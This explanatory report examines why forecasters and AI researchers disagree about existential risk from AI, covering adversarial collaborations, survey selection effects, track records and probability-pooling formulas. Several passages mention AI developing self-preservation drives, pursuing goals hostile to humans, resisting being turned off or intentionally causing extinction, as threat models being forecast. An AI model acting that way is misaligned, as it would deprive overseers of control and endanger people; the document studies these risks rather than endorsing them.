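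The conditional forecasts may be unreliable. After ten minutes on a question about two AI disasters with rising death tolls, the median concerned participant would have raised the risk of existential catastrophe to 37% if the disasters happened. After about an hour on a later version of the question, the median estimate was 17%, below the group's unconditional median. Concerned participants also often said that new policies would barely affect their estimates, yet a few of them lowered those estimates substantially during the project because policymakers were paying attention to AI.

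### The next thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and included outcomes less extreme than extinction. These were the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group put the chance of extinction or at least one of these outcomes at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The medians for separate periods look very different.

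| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because the median for each row can come from a different person.)

The concerned group thought of AI as a danger that humanity would either survive or not in the next few decades, while the sceptics thought the danger was spread over centuries. Both groups expected powerful AI, defined as AI better than people at more than 95% of the mental work that matters to the economy, before 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But they disagreed about when AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never.

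The sceptics attributed those four centuries to practical obstacles. They thought that a few important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use what they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, and the median concerned participant gave 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, which counts slightly against the sceptics' expectation of slow change. But those forecasts were about test scores, and a sceptic could be wrong about them and still be right about the practical obstacles in factories and laws.

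Participants also disagreed about whether faster economic growth would mean more danger. They estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the sceptical group, and every sceptic gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant. But when asked what such growth would imply, ten of the 22 participants thought it would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable machines, while others took it as a sign that the dangerous machines had arrived. Agreement on how fast AI will change the economy would therefore leave much of the disagreement about risk unresolved.

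The 40% and 30% estimates are also less similar than they appear, because the two groups were worried about different things. By 2100, the sceptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in well-being, twice the concerned group's figure. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction, while the sceptics gave 0.02%.

### Which side has to prove its case

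Many sceptics reasoned that extinction requires a long chain of events. Someone has to build superhuman AI, it has to have goals incompatible with human life, people have to fail to stop it, and it has to kill everyone, including those in remote places. The concerned group applied the same reasoning to survival, arguing that it too requires a long chain of events.

An estimate can depend heavily on whether the forecaster lists the steps needed for extinction or the steps needed for survival. If extinction needs five things to happen, each with a probability of 30% once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If survival instead needs five things to go right, each with a probability of 90%, the chance that they all do is 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of extinction. None of the individual probabilities looks unreasonable, but the resulting odds of extinction differ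 by a factor of 285.

Both methods are mathematically sound. The first goes wrong if there are routes to extinction that aren't on its list, or if one early failure makes all the later ones likely. The second goes wrong if humanity could do without some of the things on its list. So it matters that the one thing the sceptics left out of their summary of the concerned case was the argument that mirrors their own.

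The groups also compared AI with different historical precedents. The sceptics pointed to humanity's long survival and to false alarms about earlier technology, such as the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. The concerned group pointed to the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but sceptics applied this to the claim that everyone will die, while concerned participants applied it to the claim that people will go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are.

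Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. A reader of the summary suggested that this has less to do with temperament than with the position being defended, because sceptics can point out that AI has never wiped anyone out, while anyone who expects that to change has to explain why. Another reader replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable, and that most of them turn out to be wrong. That seems right, and it is a reason to lower an estimate, but it doesn't establish by how much. The base rate for how mammals fare when a more intelligent species has power over them is not reassuring either.

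Knowing whether the concerned participants also trust such arguments on other subjects would help explain the disagreement. If they do, the two groups have different habits of reasoning, and researchers could test which habit leads to better forecasts. Otherwise, the concerned participants may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold.

### Knowing the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers a simpler explanation, that most machine learning researchers may never have encountered the case for concern. In this survey, the people least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. Severin Field, who ran it, emailed 1,090 people, mainly those who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came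 from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey.

Field asked how well respondents knew four AI safety terms and how much they agreed with nine statements. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted general AI sooner. People in the second saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

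Many respondents didn't know AI safety terms. For example, 63% didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. It is the idea that agents with very different goals would still want some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

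People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was modest (−0.23). Squaring it gives about 0.05, so familiarity with the term is associated with about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

The association also can't show whether reading makes people worry or the reverse. A person's job may also explain both, since a safety researcher has to know the terms and probably took the job out of concern. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, but their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. Even a few people whose answers differ that much from the rest could produce much of the correlation. Knowing a field's vocabulary also doesn't show that the field is right, since people who know astrological terms are presumably more likely than others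 to believe in astrology.

Field did include a small experiment that bears on causation. The 87 respondents who reached it each read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that any passage had an effect. With only about 22 readers per passage, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The effect of reading one short passage is also weak evidence of what a year of study would do.

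The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence on that point. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, could state most of the opposing case, and ended with an estimate of 0.12%, so ignorance can't explain their low estimate. It could still explain the estimates of machine learning researchers who fill in a survey between other tasks. Field's sample may understate how many of them are unfamiliar with AI safety, because those who know about it had more reason to reply.

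### Who enters a field and who answers a survey

Few people choose to work on AI safety unless they already believe the danger is serious, so safety researchers would give high estimates even if their research had taught them nothing. Agreement among a hundred safety researchers is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people picked at random who then studied the question. This doesn't discredit the researchers' estimates, since some of them presumably looked at the evidence first and changed careers because of it.

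Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title by answering short-run questions, for which it is usually right to predict that things will stay roughly as they are. Selecting people this way may favor those with sound judgment, those with a strong habit of predicting continuity, or both. That habit would make their forecasts worse if AI did break with the past.

The groups' social ties also differ. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an Effective Altruism meetup. These attendees may have heard the case for worrying about AI there, or gone because they were already worried.

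Who chooses to answer a survey can also affect its results. People with ties to AI safety or Effective Altruism made up 14% of those invited to the institute's expert panel but 28% of those who answered, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else. A difference that large can move a median a long way.

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Share who reply | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
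| 1% | 550 | 10% | 55 |
| 5% | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 25% | 50 |

Suppose a survey on AI risk goes to 1,000 people, and more than half of them would answer 1%, making that the true median. Only 155 reply, and the middle answer, the 78th from the bottom, is 5%. The survey's figure is five times too high, although nobody has lied and a 15.5% response rate is ordinary. Sending the same survey to ten times as many people wouldn't help, because those with higher estimates would still be more likely to reply.

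The example's response rate is close to that of the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, whose median was also 5%, but the example isn't evidence that their figure is wrong. Their invitation did not mention risk, which gave worried people less reason to reply. The bias could also run the other way if annoyance with the subject made sceptics more likely to reply. Reweighting hardly changed the panel's forecasts of AI progress and adoption, but those may depend much less on a person's social circle than a forecast of catastrophe does.

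### Money, reputation and friends

Each side has an explanation for why the other says what it does. These explanations are easy to come up with, but there is little evidence for them.

Companies that sell AI have a reason to play down the danger, since frightened customers and legislators are bad for business. They also have reasons to play it up, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and heavy safety rules can hurt small competitors more than large firms. AI safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is serious, and a researcher there who decided it was negligible would undermine the case for their own job. But these organisations also gain by showing that their work is reducing the risk.

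Academics have more freedom to disagree with an employer, but they need grants and the respect of their colleagues. That may keep estimates down in departments where talk of extinction sounds like science fiction, though the attention public warnings receive may push some estimates up. Professional forecasters depend on their accuracy records, but those records will never include a question about 2100, so being wrong about it in either direction won't hurt them. They do have a stake in the idea that base rates and caution work everywhere. The tournament's prizes for predicting other people's forecasts may also have discouraged unusual forecasts, although participants gave their own beliefs separately and without payment.

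A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that safety researchers are more tempted to hold on to their estimates than superforecasters are. If the researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. This argument has some merit, but superforecasters are known for staying calm when others panic, and that role is attractive too.

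Comparing people whose interests differ is one way to test these explanations. If commercial interest had a strong effect, industry researchers should give clearly lower estimates than academics. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, both groups had medians of at least 5%, and the institute's panel showed no systematic difference between industry staff and other experts on AI progress. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated (averages of 3.57 and 3.27), but they were less inclined to call safety work a waste of time. All this evidence is limited because few respondents work at the companies that build the most capable systems, where the most money is at stake.

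Money probably doesn't explain the deadlock in the adversarial collaboration, because participants were paid by the hour whatever they concluded. Loyalty to friends and colleagues is a more plausible reason, since each group said it would learn a lot from its own side and little from the other, but trust in people who reason well would produce the same answers. Temperament may matter too. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, which suggests that they were more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new ideas, but nobody has measured either trait.

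### How much each explanation could account for

These explanations overlap, so the disagreement can't be divided cleanly among them. Someone who accepts the case for concern is more likely to learn its vocabulary, take a job in AI safety, make friends there and answer the next survey.

Different expectations for 2030 explain very little of the disagreement. The best crux removes only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk could explain some of the lower estimates among machine learning researchers, but almost none of the scepticism among superforecasters who have studied those arguments. Selection could explain a lot. It produced the gap in the adversarial collaboration by design, and a fivefold shift like the one in the worked example would cover most of the eightfold difference between AI specialists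 and superforecasters at the end of the tournament. That is an upper estimate, because nobody has shown that selection shifted the tournament's medians that much. Incentives could matter at the companies that surveys rarely reach, but researchers who have compared industry with academia found only small differences.

The choice of outcome and period has the largest measurable effect on how much the groups disagree. Their odds that AI will destroy humanity, or nearly so, by 2100 differ by a factor of 208. That factor falls to about 6.5 for a broader set of bad outcomes by the same date, and to about 1.6 when the period is extended to a thousand years. So the groups disagree mostly about whether AI will destroy or nearly destroy humanity this century, and much less about whether it will do terrible harm at some point.

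The remaining explanation is disagreement about whether to start from a long record of survival or from the fate of less intelligent species. No survey has measured how much of the gap this accounts for, but the two five-step calculations, which end at 0.24% and 41%, show that it alone could produce the whole gap.

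## Which group has been more accurate so far

Neither sceptics nor worried experts have been clearly more accurate so far, so their past forecasts don't yet show whose way of reasoning works better. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known outcomes, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. The experts were closer on AI, but they too expected much slower progress than occurred.

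### The 38 questions

The questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. For its main comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute used experts' forecasts only on questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

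A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which made them easy for the algorithms. The no-change algorithm would also give an AI catastrophe a probability of zero, and that forecast would score perfectly every year until a catastrophe happened.

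Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant to around the 84th percentile. Weak evidence suggested that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. The gain from combining forecasts was more than five times the largest gap between groups, so on these questions combining forecasts mattered much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

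Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

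Experts expected more technological change than superforecasters did on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Different specialists answered the two sets of questions, so the pattern isn't one group's habit. But people may generally expect a lot from the technology they work on. If so, AI experts would seem to be good forecasters because AI happened to advance quickly.

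### The AI questions

Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

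| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The ratio of 8.6 to 2.3 overstates the experts' lead on the Olympiad. Scored as a yes-or-no question, their forecast has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' has 0.95, where lower is better. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

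It is also hard to say how much evidence the four results provide together. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, we could multiply these ratios using Bayes' rule, and the outcomes would favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of about 65. But all four depend on how fast the same kind of AI improves. If they amount to a single test, the factor is only about three.

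### Why both groups were too slow

Neither group expected the resources behind AI to grow as fast as outside estimates suggested. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year. Superforecasters expected 6% to 11%, and experts (from all fields, not just AI) expected 6% to 20%. Some forecasters argued that the cost of training had been steady for years and that companies were cutting back.

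Both groups also expected smaller gains from better algorithms, which let developers get the same result with less computation. Epoch estimated that these algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of computation by 1.6 to 4.5 a year. The superforecasters' range was 1.2 to 1.6, and the experts' was 1.4 to 1.7.

Small differences in growth rates compound quickly. Over three years, effective training resources would grow about 5-fold at the top of the superforecasters' two ranges, about 8-fold at the top of the experts' ranges, and 10-fold even at the bottom of Epoch's. These figures exclude gains from cheaper hardware. The superforecasters also started from a lower estimate of current spending, $35 million compared with $60 million for both the experts and Epoch.

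The tournament's forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, but that timing can't be the whole explanation. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a separate forecasting experiment on benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, reviewed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Superforecasters at Hypermind, a forecasting company, underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Knowing the subject may have helped the researchers understand why they had been wrong.

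Forecasters who underestimate AI's performance on benchmarks don't necessarily underestimate everything about AI. In an older analysis published by Open Philanthropy, Metaculus forecasts were too low for benchmarks but too high for computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the participants who did best on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the sceptics nor the concerned can claim that the most accurate forecasters in the tournament tended to agree with them.

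A null result like this can rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one. If the test covered 110 people, roughly the number who finished the tournament, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26. But 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely. If half of the variation in scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as about 0.26 in the data, and the test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 70% of the time.

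Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, and a good forecast of the price of hydrogen may say little about someone's judgment of superhuman machines. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasters who were already worried

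Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a later test of a very different group. The AI Digest, a website about AI, recruited most of the 421 forecasters through its newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of the 421 gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best system scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and slightly too high for a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

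The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did so. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

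These results count against the idea that worried people systematically exaggerate AI progress. They don't show that worried people forecast better than superforecasters, because no group of superforecasters took the same test, and predicting one year ahead is much easier than predicting three. In the survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

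### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which only one had been solved. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All categories of experts, the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the 2030 medians at 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

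Within 15 months AI had helped to solve two. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model.

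Many panelists with low forecasts had argued that the current kind of AI couldn't produce the necessary new ideas. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems. Panelists with high forecasts often relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of them. The second group judged what AI could do much more accurately, though OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, published the Navier–Stokes solution.

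The Forecasting Research Institute had not announced a resolution to the forecasting question by early December 2026, and the first deadline is December 31, 2027. Under the rules published by Murphy and colleagues, the Clay Institute must credibly report that a solution was found either by AI or by people who testify to substantial AI assistance. The assistance counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely without AI. The panel may need to debate this, since Quanta Magazine traces the background to the Navier–Stokes result through a series of human discoveries from 2013 onwards.

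The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". On December 4 the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof historic, but warned that people would have to work arduously to understand the proof, and defended an "unhurried" evaluation. These statements may already be the credible reports that the question requires, if it is read leniently. On a strict reading, the institute must first accept a solution under its prize rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The 2027 question would then resolve "no", even though AI had done the mathematics more than a year before the deadline.

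Who forecast well also depends on how the question is read. Mayland, the superforecaster who described his methods for the institute, noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030. If the 2027 question resolves "no", his Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for the median expert. If it resolves "yes", his score will be 0.96 and the median expert's 0.81, so reading the rules carefully will have made his score worse.

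The question doesn't show whether experts or superforecasters were more accurate, because their medians were almost identical. The 10% figure is also weaker evidence that they underestimated AI than it seems. Someone could have answered 10% while thinking that AI would probably solve a problem by 2027, if they expected the Clay Institute to take years to accept the solution.

### How the panel changed its views

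The panel has become more impressed by AI since it began. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's ten-level scale for technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, closing roughly half of their gap with the experts. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individual changes varied a lot, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one.

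On one measure, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates the length of the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI can complete at least 80% of the time. The median superforecaster expected this length to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected it in 2030.

Both groups may still be too cautious. Their median forecasts were that the figure would reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened in April. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Unless progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year, both medians were too low.

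A larger impact is not necessarily harmful. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### What faster progress implies about risk

People who underestimated AI progress have a reason to raise their estimate of AI risk, but a catastrophe requires more than capable AI. The AI must also pursue harmful goals or serve people who do, safeguards must fail, and society must respond too late. Suppose someone gives dangerous AI a 40% chance of arriving this century and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 2%. Becoming certain that it will arrive would raise their overall estimate to 5%. It can't go higher unless they also come to think that a catastrophe is more likely once dangerous AI arrives.

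Forecasters' own conditional estimates suggest that they should multiply their risk estimates by about two to four if they accept that AI will advance quickly. The tournament's superforecasters roughly quadrupled their median for AI-caused extinction, to 1%, when they assumed human-level or transformative AI by 2070. The expert panel's median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 doubles if progress up to 2030 is rapid. These conditional estimates already allow for the possibility that faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

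In the institute's study of biological risk, AI matched expert virologists years before most of the specialists had expected. By the specialists' own conditional estimates, those who were wrong about the date should multiply their estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic by five if nothing else changes, but raise it by only a third if AI companies and DNA suppliers adopt the safeguards in the study.

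The argument for a larger correction is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. If superforecasters missed AI progress because they generally expect continuity, the same habit may explain why they think humanity would probably survive human-level AI, in which case their 1% estimate is also too low. However, they expected too much change in climate technology, so they don't underestimate change everywhere, and their accuracy in the tournament didn't predict their views on risk. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also notes that participants agreed much more about near-term AI than about its risks, so most of their disagreement about risk probably has causes other than their near-term forecasts.

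Errors in forecasting how society responds to AI could matter as much as errors in forecasting AI itself. The 421 forecasters expected public concern to rise much more in 2025 than it did, so anyone who was counting on that concern to produce strong safeguards has reason to be more worried. Faster AI progress may also reduce some risks, for example by helping defenders find software flaws before attackers do.

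A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is advancing quickly has good reason to double or even quadruple their old estimate of the risk. A tenfold increase would require evidence that AI systems are harder to align than they had assumed, or that safeguards are weaker, and an AI system winning a gold medal in mathematics isn't evidence of either.

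## Formulas for combining probabilities

Since neither side has clearly forecast better, an outsider may want to combine their estimates instead of choosing between them. Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989) reviewed the research and concluded that combining forecasts improves accuracy substantially, and that simple formulas often work about as well as complicated ones. For AI risk, though, the choice of formula greatly affects the result. With equal weight on the concerned participants' 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%, three common formulas give 10%, 1.7% and 0.03%.

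### Five formulas and one example

In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the estimates from lowest to highest, and O₁ to Oₙ are their odds. The weights w add up to 1, and here each group gets a weight of one half.

| Method | Formula | Result for 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | the middle estimate, or the midpoint of the middle two | 10.06% |
| Trimmed mean | (pₖ₊₁ + … + pₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k) | 10.06% |
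| Linear pool | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ | 10.06% |
| Logarithmic pool | O = O₁^w₁ × … × Oₙ^wₙ, then p = O/(1 + O) | 1.70% |
| Extremized pool | the pooled odds O raised to a power a above 1 | 0.03% when a = 2 |

The median is a good choice if most people are roughly right and a few are badly wrong, but it is unstable when people form two camps. If 11 people say 20% and 11 say 0.12%, the median is 10.06%. If one person then switches from 0.12% to 20%, the median jumps to 20%.

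A trimmed mean leaves out the k lowest and k highest estimates and averages the rest. It assumes that the most extreme answers are mostly mistakes. With the answers 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%, dropping one from each end reduces the mean from 19.6% to 2.7%. If the person who said 90% was the only one who understood the problem, trimming discards the best answer. Trimming also doesn't resolve a split between two equal camps, because it removes the same number of people from each. With only two estimates, dropping one from each end leaves none to average.

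The linear pool is a weighted average of experts' probabilities. Yu, Taylor and Meng describe it as the most common way to combine them. It is the right choice if one group has the correct estimate and nobody can tell which.

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the groups' odds. The two groups' odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012, so the pooled odds are √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. This method suits groups that have the same evidence but interpret it differently.

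Extremizing moves the pooled estimate further from 50%. Squaring the odds of 0.0173, for example, gives 0.0003, or about 1 chance in 3,300. Squaring is right if each group has separate evidence and would have estimated 50% without it.

The formulas' results differ much less when the estimates are closer together. For the 2022 tournament's final medians on AI-caused extinction, 3% and 0.38%, the linear pool is 1.7% and the logarithmic pool is 1.1%, a ratio of about 1.6. For 20% and 0.12%, the ratio is 5.9. When both probabilities are small and one is r times the other, the linear pool is larger by a factor of about (1 + r)/(2√r). This factor is about 5 when r is 100 and about 50 when r is 10,000.

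### Doubt about who is right, and separate evidence

Suppose one group has weighed all the evidence properly and the other's estimate adds no information. An outsider who can't tell which is which should give each group a 50% chance of having weighed the evidence properly, so the outsider's probability of catastrophe is ½ × 20% + ½ × 0.12%, or 10.06%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool on these grounds.

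The outsider may instead think that both groups know something. The logarithmic pool is only partly right for groups with separate evidence, though people often recommend it for them. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* shows this with a coin example. You and a colleague start with the same beliefs about a possibly biased coin. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and your colleague sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together you have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses. If you combine your probabilities for each possible bias with a logarithmic pool, you get the beliefs of someone who saw 50 heads in 100 tosses, which is the right proportion of heads but only half the evidence.

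Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend the logarithmic pool when people share all their information but interpret it differently, and multiplicative pooling when each person has private information. For example, if several experts independently found evidence that raised a low probability to 90%, the combined probability should be above 90%.

The correct combined probability can be much higher than either forecast. For example, two forecasters might predict an event that happens half the time, each using a separate instrument that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each forecaster is well calibrated when saying 80%. But when both say 80%, the event happens 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) of the time, or about 94%. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 80%, while squaring the odds of 4 to 1 gives the correct odds of 16 to 1.

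Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average (linear pool) of different, well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated because it stays too close to the middle. *Average probabilities, not log odds* accepts that averaging is wrong when forecasters have independent evidence.

Squaring works in the instrument example because the event happens half the time. In general, the calculation needs the probability that both forecasters started from. If O₀ is the odds at that starting point, each forecaster's evidence has multiplied the odds by O₁/O₀ or O₂/O₀, so the combined odds are

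O₀ × (O₁/O₀) × (O₂/O₀) = O₁O₂/O₀.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both give an event a 25% probability. If they started at 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 10%. If they started at 10%, each has found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 50%. The same calculation for the concerned and sceptical groups also gives very different answers depending on the starting probability.

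| Probability both groups started from | Combined estimate for 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

The top row matches the result of squaring the pooled odds. With a prior probability of 50%, even the concerned group's 20% counts as evidence against a catastrophe, so the result is lower than both groups' estimates. With a prior of 0.1%, the same 20% is strong evidence for a catastrophe. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* likewise argues that extremizing should move an estimate away from the prior, rather than towards whichever of 0% or 100% is nearer.

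The two groups disagree about the starting odds, so anyone who chooses a value for O₀ is taking a side. They had also spent eight weeks exchanging arguments, so much of their evidence was shared, which is a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool's 1.7% to the extremized 0.03%. An outsider who thinks one side is making a basic error, but can't tell which, has a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean of 10%.

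### Estimates close to zero

The logarithmic pool is very sensitive to small probabilities, but they barely affect the linear pool. The table holds the concerned group's estimate at 20% and varies only the sceptics' estimate.

| Sceptics' estimate | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 6.7% |
| 0.12% | 10.06% | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 30 million | 10% | 0.009% |
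| 0 | 10% | 0 |

In the bottom row, the sceptics' zero makes the combined probability zero, whatever the concerned group's estimate. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) quotes Genest and Zidek, who called such zeros "vetos". Similarly, an estimate of 100% makes the combined probability 100%.

A veto is useful when the person who gives an outcome zero probability knows it is impossible. Suppose someone tosses two coins. One witness sees only that the first landed heads, and the other sees only that the second landed tails. Each gives zero probability to the outcomes they have ruled out. A logarithmic pool of their probabilities for the four outcomes correctly gives heads-then-tails a probability of 100%. A linear pool would give some probability to outcomes that one of the witnesses knows are impossible.

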